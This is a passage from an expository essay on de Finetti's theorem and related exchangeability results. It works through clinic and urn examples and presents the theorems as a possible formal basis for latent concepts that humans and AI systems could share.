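# Exchangeability theorems as a formal basis for concepts shared by humans and AI

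## The question and the terms it needs

Exchangeability theorems are results in probability theory about observations whose order carries no information. The best known is de Finetti's theorem, which implies that an agent who assigns an infinite sequence of observations the same probability in every order must predict as if a hidden quantity governed them all. The theorems are relevant to AI because hidden quantities are a natural way to represent concepts mathematically. People infer an infection or a temperature, for example, from what they observe directly, and use it to predict further observations. If symmetry in the data determined which hidden quantities a reasoner must use, a human and an AI that learned from the same data would be certain to share some concepts.

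In *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) give two agents the same table, with one case in each row and one property in each column. Each agent builds a probabilistic model of how the rows are generated. The two models make the same predictions, but their hidden variables may still differ. In an earlier essay by the same two researchers, *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models it with a big, complicated neural network. Their odds agree on every bet they try to set up, but this does not obviously settle whether anything in Bob's network corresponds to the bias of Alice's die.

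Much AI safety research needs an answer to this question. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of neural networks, often try to reduce a network to a simpler circuit. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that most of the value for alignment lies in the harder task of matching structures inside the network to things in the world that humans already represent. The same problem arises when an AI has to learn human values. People cared about their friends and about trees long before anyone knew of quantum fields, so the objects of their values are variables in their own models of the world. An AI needs counterparts of those variables to pursue those values.

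Existing words may not be enough to convey concepts between humans and AI. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that intelligences this different need new language to communicate. In the experiments reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the internal representations of those words, on examples of a concept. Some of the model's own paraphrases of a new word looked odd or unrelated to human readers, yet consistently produced the same behaviour as the word. The researchers call these paraphrases "machine-only synonyms".

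### Same predictions, different insides

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) connects the difficulty with the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, noting that two models can make all the same falsifiable predictions and still have radically different internal structures. It cites Quine's *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), which gives the example of swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new theory contradicts the old one as worded, because the two contain incompatible statements about "electrons", but every observable prediction stays the same. Quine considered these to be two formulations of one theory. According to *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015), he counted two formulations as the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and reinterpreting the predicates of one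 can make it logically equivalent to the other.

Quine called it an open question whether there are rival theories that no re-reading could reconcile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he found it hard even to state the thesis that such theories exist in a form that was not trivial. His work is therefore better cited for raising the worry than for showing that it is justified.

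Quine's argument about translation is more drastic. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits everything the speaker does, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that no fact settles which translation is right, so better evidence would not help. Alice and Bob's problem is milder because each model contains definite variables, and one can ask mathematically whether a variable in one determines a variable in the other.

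Some evidence also counts against the worry. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word. They also note that neural networks seem to contain representations of concepts that humans recognise. They find that a guarantee is still missing, and they provide one for a special class of hidden variables that they call natural latents.

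### The table and its probabilities

Take a clinic that records whether each patient has a fever and a cough.

| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | yes | yes |
| Patient 2 | no | no |
| Patient 3 | yes | no |
| … | … | … |

Each row is a sample and each column is a feature. Suppose an infection can cause both fever and cough. Infected patients have each symptom with probability 0.9, and everyone else has each with probability 0.1. Given whether a patient is infected, the two symptoms are independent. In a mild season one patient in eight has the infection, and in a bad season seven in eight do. The two kinds of season are equally likely, and all the records come from a single season.

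Neither the season nor the infection has a column in the table. Both are *latents*, variables in an agent's model that the agent does not observe but that help explain what it does observe. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* also applies the term to a toddler's idea of a ball, because the toddler observes only sights and touches and infers the ball from them. The essay assumes only that a probabilistic model often describes the behavior of brains and networks well, not that they run explicit probability calculations.

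The *joint distribution* of several variables lists the probability of every combination of their values. For one patient, with the season unknown, the probabilities are 0.41 for fever with cough, 0.41 for neither symptom, and 0.09 for each symptom alone. These four numbers are also a *predictive distribution*, the probabilities an agent assigns to observations after averaging over its latents. An agent who had never heard of infections could predict this patient's symptoms equally well with the same four numbers.

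Agreement on a predictive distribution is a strong assumption. A reader of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objected that two agents hardly ever see the same data, and it was conceded in reply that the model is a toy in that respect. But the assumption only requires Alice's and Bob's predictions to agree for the variables in the table. They may have learned from different sources and may disagree about the rest of the world.

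Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if they are independent once the agent knows the third. Fever and cough are not independent in the clinic: a fever raises the probability of a cough from 0.5 to 0.82. But the probability of a cough is 0.9 among infected patients and 0.1 among the rest, whether or not they have a fever. So the two symptoms are conditionally independent given the infection.

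A sequence of observations is *exchangeable* if its joint probability is the same in every order. For any three patients, the probability that exactly the first two have a fever is 0.08, and it is the same for exactly the last two, or exactly the first and third. The patients are not independent, however, because one patient's fever is evidence of a bad season and raises the probability that the next patient has a fever from 0.5 to 0.68. Observations that are independent and identically distributed are always exchangeable, but this example shows that exchangeable observations need not be independent. The records would not be exchangeable if the infection spread from week to week, because their order would then matter.

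This table involves two kinds of conditional independence that are easy to confuse. The rows are independent of each other given the season, which is *sample-level independence*. The entries within a patient's row are independent of each other given that patient's infection status, which is *feature-level independence*. Knowing the season is not enough to make the entries within a row independent, because even in a season known to be bad, a patient with a fever is more likely to cough than a patient without one.

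The remaining terms measure uncertainty and error. The *entropy* of a variable Y is

H(Y) = Σ P(y) log₂ (1/P(y)),

in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns X. An agent who does not know the season starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given patient has the infection, and the patient's two symptoms reduce it to about 0.26 bits. When H(Y | X) is zero, X determines Y, or in other words Y is a function of X.

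*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution Q is from another distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average loss, in bits, from predicting with Q when P is correct, and it is zero only if the two are the same. Treating fever and cough as two separate fair coin tosses would give each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, and ignoring the link between them would lose about 0.32 bits per patient. Wentworth and Lorell also use KL divergence for conditions that hold only approximately. They call variables conditionally independent to within ε bits if the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one that conditional independence would imply is at most ε.

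### Two senses in which latents can match

Suppose Alice writes 1 for an infected patient and 0 for a healthy one, while Bob writes 0 for infected and 1 for healthy. Anyone who knows one value can work out the other. Latents like these are *equivalent*, meaning that each is a function of the other, so the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. Quine's exchange of "electron" and "molecule" is the same sort of relabelling.

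Two latents are *equal in law* if they have the same joint distribution with the observables. Alice's and Bob's codes are not equal in law, because a 1 tends to go with fever in her records and with no fever in his. This difference is harmless, and a dictionary between the two codes would fix it.

The opposite case, in which two variables are equal in law but not equivalent, is more troubling. Suppose Bob adopts Alice's entire model, including its code. For the same patient, each of them fills in the missing infection value with their own random draw, using the probabilities that the symptoms warrant. Each writes "infected" with probability 0.99 if the patient has both symptoms and 0.5 if the patient has just one. Alice's value and Bob's value have the same joint distribution with fever and cough, so they are equal in law. But they differ with probability 0.11, and knowing Alice's value leaves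 about half a bit of uncertainty about Bob's, so they are not equivalent. A blood test would show who was right about the patient, but the table doesn't include blood test results.

Neither agent's model contains the other agent's latent, so a claim that one latent determines the other presupposes some joint distribution over both. Talk of "the same latent" tends to hide this. The example brings it out, though it may look contrived because real agents do not fill in their concepts by tossing coins. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* assumes that the two models have no informational connection except through the data, and the two draws in the clinic satisfy that assumption.

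Psychologists ran into a version of this in the 1920s. Charles Spearman had explained the correlations between people's scores on different tests by a common factor, general intelligence. Wilson, reviewing Spearman's 1927 book, noticed that more than one constructed factor could serve as that common factor. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, sets out the mathematics for factor analysis, which models many observed scores as weighted sums of a few latent factors plus noise. Even when every parameter of the model is fixed, infinitely many random variables satisfy all its assumptions for a given factor. Each is the best linear prediction of the factor from the scores plus an arbitrary random remainder. If ρ is the correlation between the factor and that best prediction, the correlation between two of these variables can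 be as low as 2ρ² − 1. This minimum is about zero when ρ is about 0.71, so two psychologists could agree on every parameter and still rank the same people by uncorrelated factors.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much this indeterminacy matters. Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that the scores only leave some uncertainty about the factor, and that reporting this uncertainty deals with the problem. Peeters holds that this only describes the indeterminacy in another way. The dispute seems to be partly about what the latent is used for. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) argues more generally that even when the data don't fully determine a model's latents, the model can still be used for any task whose result is the same under all the alternatives. An epidemiologist who wants to know how often infection occurs with fever needs only equality in law,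 but a doctor and an AI discussing whether a particular patient is infected need something closer to equivalence.

Statistical vocabulary does little to distinguish the two. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the data, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that this definition appears to contain no information about the values of the latent variables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), a review of the subject, says it is "not quite clear" how to define identifiability for the latent variables themselves.

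An agent that looks at a table like the clinic's may judge that the order of the rows is irrelevant, which is a judgement of symmetry. Does that judgement justify positing a latent? If a second agent makes the same judgement and the same predictions, must it posit the same latent, in either sense of "same"?

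## How de Finetti's theorem turns symmetry into a latent variable

An agent that sees only the fever column of the clinic's table, and has never heard of infections or of mild and bad seasons, can still judge that the order of the patients is irrelevant. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti showed that this judgement alone is enough to introduce a latent variable. He proved the first version, for yes-or-no observations, in 1928, according to *de Finetti's theorem and the existence of regular conditional distributions* (Potaptchik, Roy and Schrittesser, 2023).

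Write X₁, X₂, … for the observations, with 1 for a fever and 0 for none, and suppose that the sequence is exchangeable and never ends. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) state the theorem in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, there is then exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every string of n zeros and ones,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p),

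where k is the number of ones in the string.

The expression inside the integral is the probability that a coin with bias p produces that string in n independent tosses. The integral averages this probability over the possible biases, weighted by μ. The agent therefore predicts as if someone had picked a bias at random from μ, kept it secret, and tossed a coin with that bias forever. The hidden bias is the *de Finetti latent* of the sequence, and μ, the agent's probability distribution over it, is the *mixing measure*.

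In the clinic, a patient has a fever with probability 0.2 in a mild season and 0.8 in a bad one, so μ puts half its weight on each of those two numbers. For three patients of whom only the first two have a fever, the formula gives ½ (0.2² × 0.8) + ½ (0.8² × 0.2) = 0.08, the figure found earlier. An agent that had never heard of seasons but gave each string the same probability as the formula does would have the same μ, and so would have a variable that plays the same role as the season in predicting fevers.

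The easy direction of the theorem is that any mixture of coin tosses is exchangeable, because the right-hand side depends on the string only through k. The converse is surprising, since it says that every exchangeable infinite sequence is such a mixture.

### A judgement about observations only

De Finetti held that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, and this made repeated trials awkward for him. When a coin's bias is unknown, past tosses carry information about future ones, as nLab's *de Finetti's theorem* points out, although people often call the tosses independent because a coin has no memory. Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain that an agent that judged the tosses to be independent could not learn from them, because it would make the same prediction for the next toss whatever it had seen.

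The usual remedy is to treat the tosses as independent given the coin's true bias. This assumes an objective probability, as Fritz, Gonda and Perrone (2021) explain in *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability*, and a subjectivist is not entitled to that assumption. Exchangeability avoids the problem because it concerns only the agent's probabilities for what the agent can observe. The theorem then derives the bias from exchangeability.

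The bias need not exist in the world. Fortini and Petrone give the example of draws, with replacement, from an urn whose composition is unknown. The agent's probabilities have the form they would have if someone had first drawn the composition from a prior distribution, although nobody did. For Fortini and Petrone, exchangeability expresses the agent's information and is not a physical property of the draws. If the clinic's infection is in fact spreading from week to week, an agent that wrongly treats the records as exchangeable will still have a de Finetti latent, but its predictions will be poor. So symmetry justifies a latent only in the sense that an agent with that symmetry in its beliefs already predicts as though it had one.

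### Observations with more than two values

A full row of the clinic's table has four possible values, and rows in other tables may contain real numbers or images. For such data a single bias p is not enough. The latent becomes a whole probability distribution Q over the possible values of one observation, and the formula becomes

P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Aₙ) = ∫ Q(A₁) × … × Q(Aₙ) dμ(Q),

where each Aᵢ is a set of possible values and μ is now a probability distribution over probability distributions. In the clinic, Q has two possible values, one for each kind of season:

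| | Fever and cough | Fever only | Cough only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild season | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Bad season | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Probabilists call the random distribution Q the *directing measure* of the sequence. Q can be large because it assigns a probability to every possible row, and twenty yes-or-no columns allow more than a million rows.

De Finetti extended his theorem to real-valued observations in 1937, according to *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009). In 1955, Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved it for a far wider class of values, those in compact Hausdorff spaces, and showed that μ is unique there too. Their main idea was geometric. Any weighted average of two exchangeable distributions over sequences is also exchangeable, so the exchangeable distributions form a convex set. The corners of this set are the distributions under which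 the observations are independent and identically distributed. Every exchangeable distribution is a mixture of these corner distributions, just as every point of a triangle is a weighted average of its three corners.

The theorem needs some condition on the space of values. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (2017) notes that Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved it does not hold for all measurable spaces, and Potaptchik and colleagues have since characterised exactly which exchangeable sequences have the representation. The exceptions matter little for data tables, because the theorem holds on every *standard Borel space*. These spaces include all finite sets, the whole numbers and the real line, and therefore cover anything that a person or a computer could enter in a table.

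### From a shuffled urn to a coin

Mathematicians have found many proofs. One of the most intuitive, for yes-or-no observations, goes by way of an urn.

If ℓ of the first n observations are ones, exchangeability gives every arrangement of those ones the same probability. Given ℓ, the observations therefore behave like balls drawn one at a time at random, without replacement, from an urn with ℓ red balls and n − ℓ black ones. The agent's beliefs about the process can affect only its probabilities for ℓ.

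Now look at just the first K of the n observations. Given ℓ, the probability that they form one particular string with k ones is

[ℓ(ℓ − 1)⋯(ℓ − k + 1)] × [(n − ℓ)(n − ℓ − 1)⋯(n − ℓ − K + k + 1)] / [n(n − 1)⋯(n − K + 1)].

The numerator has k factors for the red balls and K − k for the black ones, and the denominator has K factors. Within each of these three groups, each factor is one smaller than the one before because each draw removes one ball.

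If K stays fixed while the urn grows very large, taking out K balls hardly changes the mix that remains. When half the balls are red, the probability that the first two draws are both red is about 0.222 with 10 balls, 0.2475 with 100 and 0.24975 with 1,000, compared with 0.25 for two heads in two tosses of a fair coin. Jacobs and Staton (2020) carry out the general calculation in *De Finetti's Construction as a Categorical Limit*. They divide every factor by n and find that if the proportion ℓ/n approaches p, the expression approaches pᵏ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵏ, which is the formula for independent tosses.

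The agent does not know the proportion ℓ/n but has a probability distribution over it. The agent's probability for the string of K observations is the average of the expression above over that distribution. It remains to show that the distribution of ℓ/n approaches a limit as n grows. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) does this with moments, where the k-th moment of a random quantity is the average value of its k-th power. The k-th power of ℓ/n is (X₁ + … + Xₙ)ᵏ / nᵏ. Multiplying out the numerator gives nᵏ products of k observations each. At most (k − 1)ᵏ nᵏ⁻¹ of these products use some observation more than once, and their share of the total goes to zero as n grows. In the remaining products the k observations are distinct, so by exchangeability these products all have the same expected value, which is the probability that the first k observations are all ones.

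Each moment of ℓ/n therefore converges. Because ℓ/n lies in a bounded interval, the convergence of all its moments implies that its distribution converges to a limit, μ. Averaging pᵏ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵏ over μ gives de Finetti's formula.

The proof needs an infinite sequence because n must grow without limit while K stays fixed. With only n observations, the agent would be left with an urn of n balls.

### The Pólya urn

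The theorem also covers processes in which nothing looks like a hidden bias. A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back together with a new ball of the same colour, so every red draw makes further reds more likely. Two reds and a black can come in three orders:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| red, red, black | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
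| red, black, red | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 |
| black, red, red | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 |

The urn holds two, then three, then four balls whichever colors are drawn, so the denominators are always the same. The numerators are 1 for the first red, 2 for the second red and 1 for the first black. Reordering the draws only reorders the numerators, so the probability stays the same. The same reasoning works for longer strings, so the draws are exchangeable.

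By the theorem, some distribution over biases must reproduce these probabilities. Jacobs and Staton show that it is the uniform distribution, under which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In K draws from the urn, the number of reds is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to K, and the same holds for K tosses of a coin with a uniformly random bias. For two reds and a black in a given order, the coin gives

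∫₀¹ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12,

in agreement with the table. An urn that starts with other numbers of red and black balls corresponds to another distribution over biases, from the family that statisticians call beta distributions.

Suppose Alice models the colours as tosses of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, and Bob models them as draws from a Pólya urn. After n draws with k reds, both give the next red a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Alice gets this number by updating her beliefs about the bias, and Bob gets it by counting the balls, since his urn now holds k + 1 reds among n + 2. They will therefore agree on every bet about the colours. Bob's model does not start with a bias, but the proportion of red in his urn settles towards a limit over an endless run, and this limit plays the same role as Alice's bias. It differs from run to run, and before the first draw it is uniformly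 distributed. The agreement covers only passive observation. If someone removed all the red balls from the urn, Bob would change his predictions, but Alice would have no reason to change hers.

### Why there is only one mixing measure

For a string of K ones, de Finetti's formula reduces to the average of pᴷ, which is the K-th moment of the mixing measure μ. This moment is therefore the predicted probability that the first K observations are all ones. In the clinic example, the second moment is 0.34, the probability that the first two patients both have a fever.

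Jacobs and Staton show that these all-ones predictions determine all the others. In the Pólya urn, the probability of two reds is 1/3 and the probability of three reds is 1/4. The third draw must be red or black, so the probability of two reds and then a black is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Similar subtractions give the probability of every other string.

The moments also determine μ itself, by a standard argument that Kirsch sketches. The moments determine the average of any polynomial in p. By a theorem of Weierstrass, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as one likes, so the moments also determine the averages of all continuous functions, and these averages determine the distribution. Two agents who give the same probability to every finite string therefore have the same mixing measure, even if one thinks in terms of coins and the other in terms of urns.

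The argument uses predictions of every length because two agents can agree on short strings and still differ greatly about the latent variable. Suppose a second agent thinks the fever rate is 0 with probability 0.18, 1 with probability 0.18, and 0.5 with probability 0.64. This agent agrees with the clinic's model on every prediction about one, two or three patients. For example, both give three fevers in a row a probability of 0.26. They first differ at the fourth patient, where the clinic's model gives four fevers in a row a probability of 0.2056 and the second agent gives 0.22.

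### The latent as a limiting frequency

Given the bias, the tosses are independent, so by the law of large numbers the proportion of ones approaches the bias. Because this holds for every possible bias, the latent of an infinite exchangeable sequence equals the long-run frequency of ones with probability one. In the general case, as Fortini and Petrone explain, the frequencies of all the possible values approach a limiting distribution, the directing measure Q. The limit is random only in the sense that the agent does not know it beforehand.

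An agent that could see the complete sequence of observations could therefore determine the de Finetti latent from it. No finite stretch of the sequence affects the latent, because deleting the first million entries leaves a long-run frequency unchanged. Fritz and colleagues use this in their proof. They show that the agent's probabilities for one observation given all the others depend only on the remote tail of the sequence, and they take these probabilities as the latent.

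Real agents see only part of the column, and how much they learn from it depends on μ. Suppose eight of the first ten patients have a fever. In the clinic, the only possible fever rates are 0.2 and 0.8, and these records are 4,096 times as likely in a bad season, when the rate is 0.8, as they are when it is 0.2. An agent that started with a uniform distribution over all rates from 0 to 1 would be much less sure after the same ten observations. Its posterior mean for the rate would be 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

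As observations accumulate, the agent's prediction for the next one approaches the same limit as the frequency. Fortini and Petrone state that this holds with probability one, but only according to the agent's own probabilities. An agent whose mixing measure puts all its weight on a bias of 0.5 has exchangeable beliefs, yet it would still predict 0.5 after a thousand fevers in a row, a run it had treated as practically impossible. An agent with exchangeable beliefs may therefore never learn the true frequency, even though exchangeability guarantees that there is a latent variable.

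### Finite sequences

De Finetti's theorem assumes an infinite sequence, but a clinic has finitely many patients, and the theorem can fail for finite sequences. If we draw both balls from an urn that holds one red and one black, red then black has probability 1/2, and so does black then red, so the two draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture of coin tosses, with p the probability of red and μ the distribution of p, two reds would have probability ∫ p² dμ(p). Two reds are impossible, so μ would have to put all its weight on p = 0. But two blacks are also impossible, so μ would have to put all its weight on p = 1, and no μ can do both. Gavalakis and colleagues credit the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

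Mixtures fail here because they cannot produce negative correlation. In a mixture, the probability of two ones is the average of p², which equals the square of the average of p plus the variance of p. Since variance is never negative, a one never makes another one less likely. In the urn, a red first draw lowers the probability of a red second draw from 1/2 to 0.

The two draws also cannot be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence. In a sequence of three, every pair would have to differ in colour, which is impossible with two colours. Longer exchangeable sequences allow less negative correlation. Since the variance of a sum is never negative, the correlation between any two of n exchangeable observations is at least −1/(n − 1), or about −0.001 when n is 1,000.

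This suggests that a short piece of a long exchangeable sequence should be close to a mixture of independent draws. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) bounds the gap in variation distance, which it defines as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so the distance runs from 0 to 2. (Many textbooks leave out the factor of two.) If n observations are exchangeable and each has c possible values, the distribution of the first k is within 2ck/n of some mixture of independent draws. If the number of possible values is unlimited, the bound is k(k − 1)/n.

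For ten patients out of a thousand and a yes-or-no observation, the bound 2ck/n is 0.04, so a suitable mixture gives the probability of every event concerning the ten patients to within 0.02. The bound that ignores the number of values is 0.09. An urn with 1,000 balls of different colours shows that this second bound cannot be much improved. Ten draws without replacement never repeat a colour, while ten draws with replacement repeat one with probability 0.044. The variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.088, and Gavalakis and colleagues recall a result of Diaconis and Freedman that no other mixture is closer to the distribution of draws without replacement.

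More recent bounds use KL divergence, which Gavalakis and colleagues call relative entropy, to measure the loss from predicting with the mixture. For observations with c possible values, the same three researchers had earlier shown that the loss is at most

(c − 1)k(k − 1) / (2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)).

This formula uses natural logarithms, so dividing its result by 0.693 gives bits. For ten yes-or-no observations out of a thousand, the loss is at most about 0.00007 bits over all ten predictions. A standard inequality then bounds the variation distance by 0.0095, about a quarter of the 1980 bound. Their 2024 paper adds a bound for observations of any kind, k(k − 1)/(2(n − k + 1)), which is about 0.066 bits for ten out of a thousand. The finite bounds hold for every space of values, including those where the infinite theorem fails.

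The mixing measure in the 2024 bound is the agent's distribution over the composition of all n observations. If the clinic has a thousand records, the latent variable is the proportion of those thousand patients who have a fever. This proportion is more concrete than a frequency over infinitely many patients, and it works almost as well for predictions about ten of the patients. The approximation fails when k is close to n. For yes-or-no observations with k equal to n, the bound 2ck/n is 4, which is more than the largest possible distance and so excludes nothing. An agent that knows the overall proportion and has seen all but one of the records can deduce the last one, which no mixture of independent draws would allow.

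### The latent as a universal object

Over the last few years, mathematicians have restated the theorem in terms of category theory, which describes a mathematical object by the maps into and out of it. Here the maps are *channels*, which take an input and return a probability distribution over outputs. For example, a channel can take the bias of a coin and return the probabilities for the number of heads in ten tosses.

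Jacobs and Staton begin with beliefs about finite experiments. An urn represents the result of K coin tosses, with a red ball for each head and a black ball for each tail. It records the number of heads and tails but not their order. An agent's beliefs are a series of probability distributions, one over the possible urns of each size. These distributions must be consistent, meaning that removing a random ball from the urn for K + 1 tosses gives the same probabilities as stopping after K tosses. Beliefs under which every count is equally likely are consistent. For example, each of the four possible three-ball urns has probability 1/4. Removing a random ball leaves one of each colour with probability 2/3 if the urn held two reds and a black, and also if it held two blacks and a red. The total probability is 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/3, which is correct because there are three equally likely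 two-ball urns. Beliefs that tails and heads strictly alternate are not consistent. If the first toss is certain to be tails, the one-ball urn must hold a black ball, but removing a random ball from the two-ball urn is equally likely to leave a red or a black one.

They prove that the interval from 0 to 1 is the *limit* of this chain of urns. Suppose any variable Y has channels to the urns of every size, and these channels fit together in the way described. Then there is exactly one channel from Y to the interval such that picking a bias through it and then tossing a coin with that bias gives the same predictions as the original channels. Every exchangeable account of the data therefore factors through the interval.

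For the clinic's fever column, Y could be the season, and the channel maps "mild" to 0.2 and "bad" to 0.8. If Y also recorded the colour of the clinic's front door, the channel's output would not depend on the colour. For the Pólya urn, Y could be the starting contents, and the channel maps one red and one black ball to the uniform distribution over biases. Whatever else an agent's hidden variables include, they affect predictions about an exchangeable column only through the bias.

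The version by Fritz and colleagues covers infinite sequences with values in any standard Borel space. They work in a *Markov category*, an abstract system in which one can run channels in sequence or side by side, copy information and discard it. They also assume that conditional probabilities exist, that the distributions over a space themselves form a space, and that one can form infinite sequences. From these assumptions alone, without integrals, they prove that every exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent ones. Their argument also covers beliefs that depend on a further parameter, such as the city where the clinic is. They could not derive the uniqueness of μ from their assumptions, so that part of the theorem still rests on analytic arguments like the one about moments. Uniqueness does hold for ordinary probability on standard Borel spaces, so nLab states the theorem as a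 universal property of the space of distributions, one that could even be used to define that space.

Crubillé (2026), in *Interpreting De Finetti's Theorem in the Category of Integrable Cones (long version)*, extends the limit of urns from yes-or-no observations to all standard Borel spaces and connects it with a construction from the theory of programming languages. Linear logic, which tracks how often an argument uses each assumption, has a special operation for data that a program may copy as often as it likes. Because the copies are interchangeable, the operation has to respect the same symmetry as an exchangeable sequence, and researchers had built it from a nearly identical chain. Crubillé proves that the two constructions are formally related. The de Finetti latent thus appears in a field where researchers were not studying unknown biases, which is some evidence that it comes from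 the symmetry itself rather than from how statisticians set up their models.

### A computer-checked proof

*Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, published by Cameron Freer in 2026, describes a proof of the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The library has more than 42,000 lines and was completed in three months with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. It proves the difficult direction in three separate ways. The first proof uses martingales, which are sequences of fair bets, and covers all standard Borel spaces. The second uses elementary estimates of averages, and the third uses ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that change over time; both cover real-valued observations with finite variance. All three had to deliver the same intermediate statement before a common final step, which served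 as a cross-check while AI models were writing much of the code. Lean's standard mathematical library lacked some of the background each proof needed, so the project had to supply it, as Freer reported in the announcement *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* (2026).

The main result in the project's documentation, *Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem*, is that three properties of an infinite sequence on a standard Borel space are equivalent: being exchangeable, being independent and identically distributed given a directing measure, and being *contractable*, which means that any m observations, taken in their original order, have the same joint distribution as any other m. The theorem asserts that a directing measure exists, but not that it is unique.

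Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved that for infinite sequences, contractability implies exchangeability, even though contractability only allows an agent to skip observations, not reorder them. So an agent that thinks it makes no difference which patients the clinic happened to record, as long as they stay in order, is also committed to thinking that their order makes no difference.

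## How the latent depends on the symmetry an agent assumes

De Finetti's theorem starts from an agent that considers the order of the observations irrelevant. Many sensible agents would assume less. They might think that order is irrelevant only among patients of the same clinic, or that each observation depends on the one just before it. These beliefs still have a weaker symmetry, and mathematicians have proved theorems like de Finetti's for several such symmetries. The latent differs from one theorem to the next, so two agents that see the same data may posit different latents if they assume different symmetries.

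### One latent for each group

De Finetti extended his theory to observations of several types. Fortini and Petrone recount his example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, an agent may treat all the tosses as one exchangeable sequence. If the coins are completely different, the agent may treat each coin's tosses as a separate sequence that carries no information about the other. If they look almost alike, the tosses of one coin still influence the agent's predictions for the other, but less directly.

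Observations that fall into groups are *partially exchangeable* if reordering them within each group leaves their joint probability the same. Swapping observations between groups may change it. The theorem for this case supplies one latent per group. With two groups, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, the formula is

P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₘ ∈ Aₘ, Y₁ ∈ B₁, …, Yₙ ∈ Bₙ) = ∫ Q₁(A₁) × … × Q₁(Aₘ) × Q₂(B₁) × … × Q₂(Bₙ) dμ(Q₁, Q₂).

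All the observations are independent given both latents, Q₁ and Q₂. The mixing measure μ is now a joint distribution over the pair, so the latents may depend on each other. The agent can learn about one group from the other only through this dependence.

Suppose a second clinic opens in the next town. Each town has its own mild or bad season, with fever rates of 0.2 and 0.8 as before, and the two seasons match with probability 0.9. A fever at the first clinic raises the probability that the next patient there has a fever from 0.5 to 0.68, but raises it only to 0.644 for the next patient at the second clinic. If the seasons always matched, both probabilities would be 0.68 and all the patients would form one exchangeable sequence. If the seasons were independent, the second probability would stay at 0.5.

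An agent's place between these extremes shifts as it learns. Catalano, Lavenant and Mascari (2025), in *Measuring Partial Exchangeability with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, work this out for two groups of measurements that scatter around two unknown means. Let ρ be the correlation between the means in the agent's initial beliefs, τ² the initial variance of each mean, and s² the variance of the scatter. After n₁ observations from one group and n₂ from the other, the correlation is

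ρ / √[(1 + n₁(1 − ρ²)τ²/s²)(1 + n₂(1 − ρ²)τ²/s²)].

If an agent starts with a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between the two group means, and each mean's prior variance equals the observation variance, the correlation falls to 0.31 after ten observations from each group and to 0.045 after a hundred. Once the agent has plenty of data from both groups, it hardly uses one group's data to predict the other. But an agent that starts with ρ = 1 stays certain that the two means are equal, whatever data it sees.

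As with full exchangeability, the agent's predictions determine the mixing measure. Statisticians can parameterize each group in different ways, such as by a rate or its logarithm, but Catalano and colleagues note that the joint distribution of Q₁ and Q₂ does not depend on this choice.

### A transition matrix as the latent

In other records, order matters because each observation depends on the one before. The simplest model of this is a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. These probabilities form a *transition matrix*, with one row for each current state and one column for each possible next state. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) identified the symmetry that corresponds to uncertainty about such a matrix.

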